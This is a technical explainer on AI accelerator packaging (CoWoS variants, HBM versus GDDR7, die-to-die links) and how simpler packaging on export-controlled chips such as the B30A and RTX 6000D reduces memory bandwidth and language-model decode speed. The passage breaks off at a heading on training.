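# Simpler chip packaging as a limit on AI accelerators exported under US controls

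## What is chip packaging, and why do AI accelerators use the advanced kind?

Chip packaging is the mounting and wiring that connects a die, a single piece of silicon carrying circuits, to other dies, to memory and to a circuit board. AI accelerators, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models, need so much data that a package that moves it too slowly can leave their arithmetic circuits idle. A company can change the parts around the die to sell a processor from the same design family with far less memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data that moves between a processor and its memory each second.

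In 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, planned products with simpler packaging for China, where US export controls restrict access to faster chips. The top chips in its Blackwell family, the B200 and B300, each join two processor dies and several stacks of fast memory in one advanced package. In *Nvidia’s new B30A chip*, Blackwood described two Blackwell products planned for China. The B30A would have one processor die and half the B300's memory, in a cheaper type of advanced package. The RTX 6000D would use graphics memory, which sits on the circuit board and needs no advanced package, with a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

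Switching to graphics memory requires a different die as well as changes to what surrounds it, even if the arithmetic units keep the same design. The circuits that drive the memory are part of the die, and they suit one kind of memory.

### From wafer to circuit board

A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. It builds the circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. One wafer holds a few dozen copies of a large AI processor. After the wafer is tested, a saw cuts it into individual chips, called dies.

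A bare die cannot go straight onto a circuit board because its contacts are far smaller and closer together than the board's. The package connects the two. In flip-chip mounting, the usual method for fast processors, a machine turns the die face down and joins it through a grid of tiny solder bumps to a substrate, a small panel of organic material with copper wiring inside. The wiring spreads out to larger solder balls on the underside, which attach the package to the board.

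The advanced packages in AI accelerators usually have one more layer, the interposer, which lies between the dies and the substrate and carries many more connections than the substrate could. The best-known version is Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry. The name follows the order of assembly, in which the chips go onto the interposer first and the interposer then goes onto the substrate (Noor, Kottur and colleagues, 2023, *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem*).

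Making an accelerator takes several companies. Nvidia and AMD design processors but own no factories, and both depend on TSMC for CoWoS packaging. The memory comes in finished stacks from another supplier. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) count only three firms that make these stacks: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

### The size limit on a single die

Foundries print circuits by lithography. A machine projects a pattern from a plate, called the reticle, onto one small field of the wafer, then moves to the next. A die normally can't be larger than one field. For extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines with a numerical aperture (a measure of how fine a detail the optics can print) of 0.33, the limit is 858 mm², according to 快科技's *良率99% 台积电5.5倍光罩CoWoS封装技术量产* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. That is roughly the area of a large postage stamp.

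To get more computing power from one chip, a designer needs more transistors, which means packing them more densely or using more silicon. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer-scale Computing*, point out that gains in density have slowed and that the reticle limit caps die area. One way round this is to make several dies and wire them so closely that they work almost as one. (Cerebras, a US chip company, instead connects neighbouring fields on the wafer and keeps the whole thing as a single chip.) Smaller dies also reduce manufacturing losses, because a stray defect ruins one small die instead of a large one, and the maker can test the dies before assembly and use only the good ones.

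Because the reticle limits the size of a die, the industry also measures interposers in reticles. A "5.5-reticle" package has an interposer of about 4,700 mm², five and a half times the area of the largest single die.

### Why HBM needs dense wiring and GDDR does not

Even an accelerator with only one processor die usually needs an interposer to connect the processor to its memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies that sit right beside the processor, and it is fast because each stack has many data connections working in parallel. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in the B300, has 1,024 of these connections, and a stack of the newer HBM4 has 2,048. Eight HBM3E stacks therefore need more than 8,000 data wires within a few millimetres of the processor's edge, plus wires for power, addresses and timing. An ordinary substrate doesn't have room for that many wires in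 that space.

Graphics memory (GDDR) uses a small number of very fast wires. Each chip has only 32 data connections, each running roughly three times as fast as one in HBM3E. Sixteen GDDR chips need 512 data wires, few enough to pass through an ordinary substrate and cross several centimetres of circuit board. However, total bandwidth is lower than with HBM because only so many memory chips fit around a processor, and moving each bit takes more energy.

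Mounting HBM on the circuit board would defeat its purpose. The Taiwanese commentary *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026) argues that the longer path would add delay, raise power use and leave the processor short of data. It says Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 and AMD's MI300 could not exist in their present form without CoWoS.

### Four ways to mount and connect dies

Flip-chip mounting on an ordinary substrate is the cheapest option, because the substrate does not come from a chip foundry. Hu and colleagues say its bandwidth between dies is limited because it has few connections for its area and because interference between neighbouring wires limits the speed of each one. It can join dies that exchange modest amounts of data, and it is enough for a single processor surrounded by GDDR memory.

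CoWoS-S places one sheet of silicon under all the dies. A foundry makes this sheet with the same kind of equipment it uses for chips, so the wires can be extremely fine. Copper-filled holes through the silicon carry power and signals down to the substrate. The sheet is expensive, however, and like a chip, it runs into the limits of lithography as it gets larger.

CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper, called redistribution layers. These layers are slightly flexible, which helps when the dies and the substrate expand by different amounts as they heat up. They can connect processors to one another and to HBM. Packages of this general type cost less than silicon ones but have fewer wires.

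CoWoS-L uses silicon only where data traffic is heavy. Small silicon bridges lie beneath the gaps between neighbouring dies, inside a moulded layer whose coarser wiring carries power and the remaining signals. Most of the dimensions in the table are from TSMC's product page, *CoWoS®*, and the figure for CoWoS-S wiring is from its annual report for 2022.

| Package | Path between dies | Finest wiring | Interposer size | What it can connect |
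|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-chip on a substrate | Organic substrate | Coarsest of the four | No interposer | Dies with modest traffic; GDDR on the board |
| CoWoS-S | One sheet of silicon | Under 1 micrometre | Up to 3.3 reticles (about 2,700 mm²) | Processor dies and HBM |
| CoWoS-R | Polymer and copper | 2-micrometre lines, 2 micrometres apart | Can exceed 3.3 reticles | Processor dies and HBM |
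| CoWoS-L | Silicon bridges in a moulded layer | Under 1 micrometre in the bridges | 3.5 reticles in 2024, larger since | Processor dies and HBM, in greater numbers |

"Simpler packaging" can thus mean two different steps down. The first is from CoWoS-L to CoWoS-S. TSMC matches the wiring in its CoWoS-L bridges to that of CoWoS-S, so this move need not slow any single HBM stack, but it leaves less room, so the designer has to remove some of the stacks and perhaps the second processor die. The second step, from any kind of CoWoS to an ordinary substrate, is more drastic because the designer has to give up HBM entirely.

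### Memory, die-to-die and chip-to-chip bandwidth

Writers on chips often say "bandwidth" without specifying which connection they mean. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a processor and its memory. Die-to-die bandwidth is the rate between processor dies inside one package. Chip-to-chip bandwidth is the rate between accelerators in separate packages, for example over Nvidia's NVLink.

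Much of the difference between them comes from distance. In 2023 Hu and colleagues compared Nvidia's H100 with Tesla's Dojo, which packs 25 processor dies into one unit. Each edge of a Dojo die could pass 2,000 GB/s to its neighbour. Separately packaged H100s could communicate at 900 GB/s over NVLink, and H100s in different servers at 100 GB/s over a network called InfiniBand. Newer products are faster, but data still moves most easily between dies that are very close together.

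Packaging affects memory bandwidth and die-to-die bandwidth the most. It determines whether a chip can use HBM and how many stacks fit, and it provides the wires between neighbouring dies. Chip-to-chip bandwidth depends more on the transmitter circuits on the die and on the cables and switches outside the package. A chip can therefore have a reduced package and a full set of external links. Blackwood reported this combination for the B30A, which was to keep NVLink.

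### What packaging does not include

The process used to manufacture a die is separate from its packaging. Names such as "3-nanometre" refer to the technology that forms the transistors, which affects how many fit on a die and how much power they use. The same foundry may do both jobs, but TSMC can also make a die that another firm packages. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was asked whether a rival's success in packaging would threaten the company's wafer business. He replied that they are "two different things".

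Packaging is also different from disabling parts of a die. A manufacturer can permanently disable some arithmetic units, memory connections or external links after the wafer is finished. The product then has lower performance but uses the same package, and it may look identical from the outside.

Links between servers run outside the package, through network adapters, cables and switches. An operator can buy a faster network for chips with slow memory, but that will not speed up the memory.

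### Who can make the most advanced packages in late 2026

TSMC leads in volume. In April, TSMC (2026) announced that it was producing 5.5-reticle CoWoS, which is much larger than CoWoS-S allows. According to 快科技, a package of that size can hold 12 stacks of HBM4. In May, a TSMC vice-president said that more than 98 per cent of these packages were usable (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). TSMC plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. The market research firm TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the mainstream package for AI chips through 2028, according to a September notice on the trade site I-Connect007.

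Intel has made larger packages, though its volumes are still small. Its EMIB method embeds silicon bridges directly in the substrate and needs no interposer. A newer form, EMIB-T, also brings power up through the bridges. At a briefing on 4 December, Intel said it had begun initial production of a 9-reticle package measuring 120 mm on each side. 권 (2026), in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*, also reported that Intel had validated HBM from three memory makers and would expand EMIB-T output from 2027. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, noted that no company had publicly committed to the technology until Microsoft did in November.

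Intel can claim the largest package, but TSMC makes the most advanced one that customers can order in quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield, and a first production run at Intel does not yet change that. Samsung also has a rival technology, I-Cube, but 黃 judges it behind in production experience. 黃 estimates that any customer who leaves TSMC will need two to three years to test and transfer a product.

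Even TSMC cannot make enough advanced packaging. Wei said in July that packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed Intel's EMIB-T as a way to relieve the shortage. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS was still in short supply in September and that Nvidia and Apple took the largest shares of TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging. TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80 per cent a year through 2027. Large rectangles also fit badly on a round wafer, which adds to the shortage, and 黃 puts the usable share at only about 45 per cent. Rectangular panels would waste less, but TSMC does not expect them to replace CoWoS soon for the largest AI processors (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*).

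### Packaging as a design choice under export limits

US export rules limit the performance of a finished chip, but the designer can choose the type of package. In April 2025 the US government imposed a limit of 1.4 terabytes (1,400 GB) per second on memory bandwidth, and Nvidia set the RTX 6000D's bandwidth at 1,398 GB/s to stay just below it. To meet such a limit, a designer can run the memory more slowly, use fewer HBM stacks or replace HBM with GDDR, which also avoids using scarce CoWoS capacity. Arithmetic speed is harder to reduce through changes to the memory, because the arithmetic circuits are on the die. The manufacturer has to design a smaller die, disable part of an existing one or, as with the B30A, put one die in the package instead of the full product's two.

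## How much bandwidth does simpler packaging cost?

Replacing a processor die's four stacks of HBM with graphics memory on an ordinary substrate cuts its memory bandwidth by a little over half but leaves its peak arithmetic speed unchanged. Compared with a full package of two dies and eight stacks, the modified die has nearly four-fifths less bandwidth, and half the peak arithmetic speed because there is one die instead of two. Both results are based on the number of wires that fit along the edge of a die and the speed of each wire.

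### Wire spacing

Bandwidth is the product of two numbers:

bandwidth (GB/s) = data wires × rate per wire (Gb/s) ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Adding wires requires finer spacing or more die edge, while running each wire faster requires more complex circuits at both ends and usually more energy per bit.

The clearest public comparison of spacing comes from Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), an open standard for links between dies in the same package. It has one version for ordinary substrates and another for silicon interposers and bridges. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) gives targets for both. The bandwidths count traffic in both directions, and the wire counts are derived from them.

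| | Standard package | Advanced package |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of solder bumps | 100–130 µm | 25–55 µm |
| Maximum link length | 25 mm | 2 mm |
| Bandwidth per mm of die edge, at 32 Gb/s per wire | 224 GB/s | 1,317 GB/s |
| Data wires per mm of die edge, at that speed | 56 | 329 |
| Energy per bit, at that speed | 0.75 picojoules (pJ) | 0.3 pJ |
| Bandwidth per mm of die edge, at 64 Gb/s per wire | 370 GB/s | 2,634 GB/s |

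At 32 Gb/s the advanced package carries 5.9 times as much per millimetre. A simple calculation from bump spacing gives about the same ratio. The bandwidth targets assume bumps 110 µm apart in the standard package and 45 µm apart in the advanced one. The finer spacing fits 2.4 times as many bumps into each row and 2.4 times as many rows into the same depth of die, so six times as many bumps fit in all. The match is partly luck, because the two kinds of link occupy different depths (about 1.2 mm for standard and 0.8 mm for advanced). *PlaceIT* (2025), a study of how to arrange dies in a package, puts the advantage at about ten times for bumps 30 to 60 µm apart.

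The wires below the bumps differ even more. *Occamy* (2025) describes a two-die research processor whose silicon interposer has memory wires every 4.1 µm, or about 240 per millimetre on each layer. *CLIPGen* (Zhu and Rovinski, 2026) uses a 30 µm-wide wire as its baseline for an organic substrate. With gaps of the same width, only about 17 fit in a millimetre.

### Die edge

Engineers call the edge of a die its shoreline. According to Design & Reuse (2025), UCIe Consortium chair Das Sharma told EE Times that many AI applications are "shoreline-limited".

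*MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for how much memory fits around a die. A die at the reticle limit measures about 26 by 33 mm. Designers usually give memory two of the four edges and keep the others for links to other processors and the rest of the server. That leaves at most 66 mm for memory. An HBM3E stack needs about 11 mm, so six fit without gaps, as around the single die of Nvidia's H200. With gaps, only two fit along each edge, for a total of four. Each of the two dies in Nvidia's B100 has that layout, according to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*.

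Wu and colleagues also list 11 mm of edge for each GDDR7 chip, which can't be right for the widest designs. At that figure, sixteen chips would need 176 mm of edge, but the largest die has a perimeter of 118 mm. Yet Nvidia sells a die with an interface for sixteen GDDR7 chips, the GB202 in its top graphics cards.

### Three packages worked through

This comparison uses three generic packages with the same kind of processor die. The first has a 512-bit GDDR7 interface running at 28 Gb/s per wire. The second has four HBM3E stacks, each with 1,024 data wires running at about 8 Gb/s. The third and largest has two dies and eight of those stacks.

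- GDDR7, one die: 512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 GB/s
- Four HBM3E stacks, one die: 4 × 1,024 × 8 ÷ 8 = 4,096 GB/s
- Eight HBM3E stacks, two dies: 8 × 1,024 × 8 ÷ 8 = 8,192 GB/s

Real products are close to this. heise online's *Cat and mouse* gives 1.7 to 1.8 TB/s for cards with the GB202 die and 8 TB/s for the B200 and B300. Each GDDR7 wire runs three and a half times as fast as an HBM3E wire, but the four-stack package has eight times as many wires.

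The gap depends on the speed of the memory. GDDR7 at 32 Gb/s would reach 2,048 GB/s, half of what four HBM3E stacks provide. Older HBM3 at 6.4 Gb/s would bring the eight-stack package down to about 6,600 GB/s with no change to its layout. Nvidia must have used fewer or slower wires in the RTX 6000D, because 512 wires at 28 Gb/s would exceed its 1,398 GB/s by more than a quarter. Simpler packaging alone brought the chip near the limit but not under it. Newer HBM widens the gap. One HBM4 stack, with 2,048 wires at 8 Gb/s, carries more than the entire GDDR7 interface at 28 Gb/s, and Wu and colleagues give a figure of up to 22 TB/s for Nvidia's Rubin, which uses HBM4.

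Memory capacity need not fall nearly as much as bandwidth. An HBM3E stack of eight memory dies holds 24 GB, so four stacks hold 96 GB and eight hold 192 GB. With twelve dies per stack, those totals rise to 144 and 288 GB. Sixteen GDDR7 chips of 3 GB each hold 48 GB. A designer can double that to 96 GB, the same as four eight-die HBM3E stacks, by putting chips on both sides of the board, with two chips sharing each set of wires, but the bandwidth stays at 1,792 GB/s.

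Moving one terabit per second at 1 picojoule (pJ, a trillionth of a joule) per bit takes one watt of power. Wu and colleagues measured about 3 pJ per bit for reading HBM3E. They estimated 5.6 pJ per bit for GDDR7 by scaling a measurement of the older GDDR6.

- GDDR7: 14.3 Tb/s × 5.6 pJ = 80 W
- Four HBM3E stacks: 32.8 Tb/s × 3 pJ = 98 W
- Eight HBM3E stacks: 65.5 Tb/s × 3 pJ = 197 W

Standby power adds roughly 5 to 20 W, depending on capacity. So the GDDR7 package uses a little less power than the four-stack one but moves less than half the data. Matching the four stacks' bandwidth with GDDR7 would take 184 W, even if there were room for the wires.

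| | GDDR7, one die | Four HBM3E stacks, one die | Eight HBM3E stacks, two dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wires to memory | 512 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 4,096 GB/s | 8,192 GB/s |
| Capacity | 48 or 96 GB | 96 or 144 GB | 192 or 288 GB |
| Power for reading at full speed | 80 W | 98 W | 197 W |
| Power per TB/s | 45 W | 24 W | 24 W |
| Peak arithmetic (one die = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

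These power figures are rough estimates. *RPU* (2026), which describes a processor design for running AI models, uses a reported 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E, which would raise the four-stack figure to 113 W. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a much larger difference between the two kinds of connection, with about 10 pJ per bit for memory on a circuit board and 2 pJ for HBM. At those rates, the GDDR7 package would use 143 W and the four-stack package 66 W.

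In practice, HBM can draw far more power than any of these estimates. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports memory power of up to 248 W, averaged over three H200s, or about 35 per cent of each processor's 700 W budget. At 3 pJ per bit, the H200's 4.8 TB/s should take only about 115 W. Energy per bit is a safer comparison than total power, and HBM uses less of it in both sets of estimates that cover the two memories.

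Dayo and colleagues attribute the extra energy to the small number of connections. With fewer pins, each has to signal faster, and faster circuits use more energy. A fast signal also weakens and spreads out as it crosses several centimetres of copper, so the transmitter and receiver have to correct the distortion.

### HBM on an ordinary substrate

A standard package could carry as much data per millimetre of edge as HBM3E needs. An HBM3E stack moves 1,024 GB/s across 11 mm of edge, or 93 GB/s per millimetre, and the UCIe target for a standard package is 224 GB/s per millimetre. But HBM3E spreads its traffic over 93 slow wires per millimetre, and a standard package has room for only 56.

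In 2026 JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, published SPHBM4, a standard that gets round this. It puts the memory dies of HBM4 on a different base die, which combines the signals from four slow wires into one fast one, so the stack needs 512 data wires instead of 2,048. At 32 Gb/s per wire, these carry 512 × 32 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, the same as an HBM4 stack at 8 Gb/s per wire. Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* gives a top speed of 46 Gb/s per wire, or 2,944 GB/s per stack, with bumps more than 90 µm apart and links up to 20 mm long.

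The longer links may make room for more memory. An Electronic Design article by an executive at Eliyan, which sells die-to-die links, says that three SPHBM4 stacks can connect to a 25 mm edge where a silicon interposer allows two. But Tom's Hardware expects the first versions to run below the top speed, with a few extra nanoseconds of delay, and says nobody can yet tell which type will use less power. The base die is hard to make, and the stacks still need HBM4 memory dies. Even so, once SPHBM4 products arrive, an ordinary substrate will no longer reliably indicate low memory bandwidth.

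### Links between two dies

The UCIe figures also show how much bandwidth is lost when two processor dies are joined without silicon between them. Suppose the dies face each other along 25 mm of edge and each wire runs at 32 Gb/s.

- Ordinary substrate: 25 × 224 = 5,600 GB/s
- Silicon: 25 × 1,317 = 32,925 GB/s

Few designs need all the bandwidth silicon offers. It could carry the substrate's 5,600 GB/s in 4.3 mm of edge and leave the rest of the edge free. At UCIe's energy targets, silicon would use 13 W for this instead of the substrate's 34 W. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) uses higher targets for the same speed, 1.25 pJ per bit for standard packages and 0.6 pJ for advanced ones. These would raise the totals to 56 W for the substrate and 27 W for silicon, which is still about half as much.

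Silicon's advantage depends on distance, however, because its fine wires have high resistance. In Zhu and Rovinski's model, a silicon wire 3 µm wide has about 29 times the resistance per millimetre of a 30 µm wire on a substrate. They simulated a single 48 Gb/s link at different lengths. Silicon used less energy over short distances, mainly because its smaller bumps store less charge, but the two used the same energy at about 10 mm. At 25 mm, with 16-nanometre circuits, silicon used 0.83 pJ per bit and the substrate 0.41 pJ.

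That is a model of one wire, and it doesn't change how many wires fit side by side. But Zhu and Rovinski calibrated part of their work to a hardware prototype that sent 48 Gb/s per wire across 30 mm of standard package, with about 155 GB/s per millimetre of edge. So an ordinary substrate is a reasonable way to connect dies that sit some distance apart, but silicon is much better for two large processor dies that almost touch.

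### When two dies can act as one processor

Two dies can work as one processor if each can use the other's memory almost as easily as its own. In the eight-stack package, if software spreads its data evenly over all the stacks, each die reads at about 4 TB/s, half from its own memory and half from its neighbour's. The link between the dies then has to carry 2 TB/s in each direction. If one die reads only from its neighbour's memory at full speed, the link has to carry 4 TB/s one way.

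Nvidia says the link between Blackwell's dies runs at 10 TB/s, or 5 TB/s each way, which is enough for both cases. The 25 mm link over an ordinary substrate would carry 2.8 TB/s each way. On paper, that is just enough for evenly spread data, but it would slow down the lopsided case. Raising the wire speed to 64 Gb/s would let the same edge carry about 4.6 TB/s each way. A designer could therefore build a two-die processor without silicon connecting the dies, but the link would use more power and more of the dies' edges. The same bandwidth needs apply to Huawei's two-die processor.

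For a program to treat the package as a single processor, the hardware needs enough bandwidth between the dies. It must also give both dies a shared set of memory addresses, keep their temporary copies of data consistent and avoid long delays. Hu and colleagues list working as a single processor as an advantage of closely joined dies, since programmers need to worry less about which die holds the data.

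Without such a link, software has to treat the dies as two processors, divide the work between them and copy data across when one needs the other's results. Nvidia sold products like this long before Blackwell. The K80, for example, had two dies on one board, connected through a relatively slow switch using PCI Express, the standard link inside servers (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). Even a 16-lane PCI Express 6.0 connection, far newer than the K80's, carries only 128 GB/s each way, about 6 per cent of the 2 TB/s needed here.

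Some designs exchange so little data between dies that a slower link hardly matters. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* compares two versions of an accelerator for generating text. The version with standard packaging had half the die-to-die bandwidth of the other and fewer memory dies, but was 98 to 100 per cent as energy-efficient.

### Why peak arithmetic speed stays the same

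The formula for peak arithmetic speed has no term for the package:

operations per second = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock rate

The number of computing units, the operations each performs per cycle and the clock speed are all properties of the die. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, each specialised AI unit in Nvidia's 2017 V100 could do 64 multiply-and-add steps per cycle. Each step counts as two operations, making 128 per cycle. The chip had 640 of these units and ran at up to 1.53 GHz, so its peak was 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion, or about 125 trillion operations per second. Slower memory would have left that peak unchanged, but the units would have spent more time waiting for data.

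The three generic packages therefore differ in processor size and in memory bandwidth per operation. Suppose each die can do 1,000 trillion operations per second. With four HBM3E stacks, it receives 4.1 bytes from memory for every 1,000 operations. Two dies with eight stacks have the same ratio, so moving from that package to the four-stack one, as Nvidia planned for the B30A, makes the processor smaller without changing the ratio. With GDDR7, the die has the same peak speed but receives only 1.8 bytes per 1,000 operations, less than half as much. How much that slows a real AI model depends on how often the model reuses each byte.

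A simpler package lowers total arithmetic speed if it holds fewer dies, and it can also do so by limiting power and cooling. A die that runs faster needs more current and gives off more heat, so if the package can't deliver the current or remove the heat, the manufacturer has to lower the clock rate. But an ordinary substrate doesn't necessarily impose a low power limit. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, with one GB202 die and GDDR7, can draw 600 W. Memory also uses part of the chip's power budget. In the H200 measurements, HBM at its heaviest load left only about 450 W of the 700 W budget for everything else, so a chip with less memory traffic may have more power available for arithmetic.

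### Why a simple package can keep NVLink

NVLink signals have to leave the package whatever is inside it. Serialisers, which are circuits on the processor die, gather bits from many slow internal wires and send them out over a few very fast pairs. The H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth is 450 GB/s each way, or 3,600 Gb/s. At 100 Gb/s per pair, this takes 36 pairs in each direction, or 144 wires in total. That is fewer than a third of the data wires in a 512-bit GDDR7 interface, and an ordinary substrate has room for them. Even in an H100, these signals pass through the interposer and then cross an ordinary substrate to reach the board.

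Sending data off the package lowers performance and takes more power in any design, including an accelerator with HBM. When UCIe launched, its backers claimed 20 times the performance of off-package links at one-twentieth of the power, a comparison that Das Sharma (2023) repeats in *SoC Construction Using UCIe*.

Nvidia has already combined NVLink with simple packaging. Its RTX A6000, a workstation card from 2020, had graphics memory (GDDR), an ordinary substrate and a 112.5 GB/s NVLink connection. That is slow by data-centre standards because the die had only a few NVLink circuits. heise online expected the China-specific chip based on GB202 to have no NVLink and to rely on PCI Express. A GDDR accelerator with fast NVLink would need a die with circuits for both and enough edge to fit them.

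## How does lower bandwidth affect training and running AI models?

Lower memory bandwidth slows a language model most while it is generating an answer. Reading a prompt depends mainly on arithmetic speed, and so does most of training. If a chip has GDDR7 in place of four HBM3E stacks, a single user of a large model gets text at less than half the speed, but the chip reads a long prompt just as quickly.

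### The roofline model

A processor can't calculate faster than its circuits allow, or faster than its data arrives. Engineers combine these two limits in the roofline model:

attainable speed = the lower of peak arithmetic speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte that moves between the processor and its memory:

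arithmetic intensity = operations ÷ bytes moved

On a graph, speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The corner is at the intensity equal to the peak arithmetic speed divided by the memory bandwidth. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts it at about 214 operations per byte for a version of Nvidia's H100 with 3.9 TB/s of bandwidth and a 16-bit peak of 835 trillion operations per second. Bandwidth limits the speed up to that point, after which the arithmetic circuits do.

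With less bandwidth, a chip must do more operations on each byte it fetches from memory to reach its peak speed. The die in the earlier comparison, with an assumed peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second, needs 250 operations per byte with 4 TB/s of HBM and about 560 with 1.8 TB/s of GDDR7. This requirement has been rising even without export rules. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years, while memory bandwidth took about twice as long to double.

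Chips fall a little short of their rated bandwidth in practice. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) gives measured values of 3.13 TB/s for an H100 and 7.4 TB/s for a GB300, about 93 per cent of their rated 3.35 and 8 TB/s.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first stage of running a model, called prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

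Prefill and decode both use the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. If each weight takes up one byte and the chip serves one user, decode performs about two operations per byte read, less than a hundredth of what the chip with HBM needs to reach its peak. In prefill, the chip can read a weight once and use it for every token in the prompt. A 1,000-token prompt therefore allows about 2,000 operations per byte read, enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy even with GDDR7.

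Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and the prompt has 10,000 tokens. Prefill takes 2 × 70 billion × 10,000 = 1,400 trillion operations, or 1.4 seconds on the assumed die. Reading all the weights once takes less than 0.04 seconds with GDDR7, and the chip can do that while it calculates. A second die would halve the 1.4 seconds, but faster memory would barely change it. (This leaves out attention, the step that compares tokens with one another, which adds more arithmetic as the prompt gets longer.)

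### Tokens per second for one user

To write one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight of an ordinary model. At 8 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 70 GB, so bandwidth sets a ceiling:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

- Eight HBM3E stacks, 8 TB/s: 8,000 ÷ 70 = 114 tokens per second
- Four HBM3E stacks, 4 TB/s: 4,000 ÷ 70 = 57 tokens per second
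- GDDR7, 1.8 TB/s: 1,800 ÷ 70 = 26 tokens per second

The eight-stack package is twice as fast as the four-stack one because it has more memory connections. The extra arithmetic capacity of its second die makes no difference here.

Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 nearly isolates the effect of bandwidth, because the chips have the same arithmetic speed but the H200 has 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth instead of 3.35. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the H200 as an upgrade aimed at decode. *The 1/W Law* (2026), an analytical study, gives the basic time for one decoding step when eight chips share Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, at 16 bits per weight. That time is 6.72 milliseconds on H100s, 4.76 on H200s and 2.95 on B200s. The H200 has 1.43 times the H100's bandwidth, and its steps are 1.41 times as fast.

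Storing the weights in 8 bits halves the H100's time to 3.36 milliseconds. A buyer with slow memory can therefore regain some speed by compressing the model, but compression helps a buyer with fast memory just as much.

Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, has much less arithmetic speed than an H100 but about 20 per cent more bandwidth, at 4 TB/s. In 2025 IFP, a US think tank, described it as slow for training but 20 per cent faster than the H100 for inference (running a finished model).

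### More users, longer contexts and sparse models

A chip can serve many users at once by batching their requests, so that it reads each weight once and applies it to one token for each user. With 8-bit weights, the 4 TB/s chip reaches its arithmetic peak at 125 users and the GDDR7 chip at about 280. With about 280 or more users, the two chips would be equally fast, each producing about 7,100 tokens per second across all users.

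In practice, memory fills up long before that. For each user, the chip stores intermediate results for every token so far, called the key-value (KV) cache, to avoid recalculating them. In Llama 3.1 70B, each token adds 2,048 values in each of 80 layers, or about 0.16 MB at 8 bits per value. A context of 8,000 tokens takes 1.3 GB. A 96 GB chip has 26 GB left after the weights, enough for only 20 users with contexts that long.

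Each user's context is different, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of it that the chip has to read. When the memory is full, every decoding step reads all of it:

| | GDDR7, one die | Four HBM3E stacks, one die | Eight HBM3E stacks, two dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 96 GB | 192 GB |
| Users with 8,000 tokens each | 20 | 20 | 93 |
| Time per decoding step | 53 ms | 24 ms | 24 ms |
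| Tokens per second for each user | 19 | 42 | 42 |
| Tokens per second in total | 375 | 830 | 3,900 |

With realistic contexts, batching raises the output of the GDDR7 and four-stack chips but does not narrow the gap between them. The eight-stack package produces nearly five times as much as the four-stack one with only twice the hardware, because it stores the weights once and has far more memory left for users. Halving a package can therefore reduce its output by more than half, unless the buyer links two of the smaller chips and splits the weights between them.

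*The 1/W Law* reports a similar result for real products. In its comparison, H200s can hold twice as many 8,000-token contexts as H100s and produce 2.1 times as many tokens per unit of energy. Memory capacity explains the doubling better than bandwidth, which the paper links it to, because eight H200s have about twice as much free memory as eight H100s once the weights are loaded.

Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, divide each layer into many experts and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits each, those parameters take up 18.5 GB, roughly a quarter of the 70 GB in the example. The maximum generation speed for one user therefore rises almost fourfold with either kind of memory.

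Sparsity also makes batching less effective. Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck said in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) that the model Kimi K2 has over 200 experts per layer but activates only eight for each token. So each expert works on fewer than one token in 25 on average. An operator would need more than 3,000 simultaneous users to give each expert the 125 tokens that an ordinary model needs to reach the 4 TB/s chip's arithmetic peak.

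### What training needs

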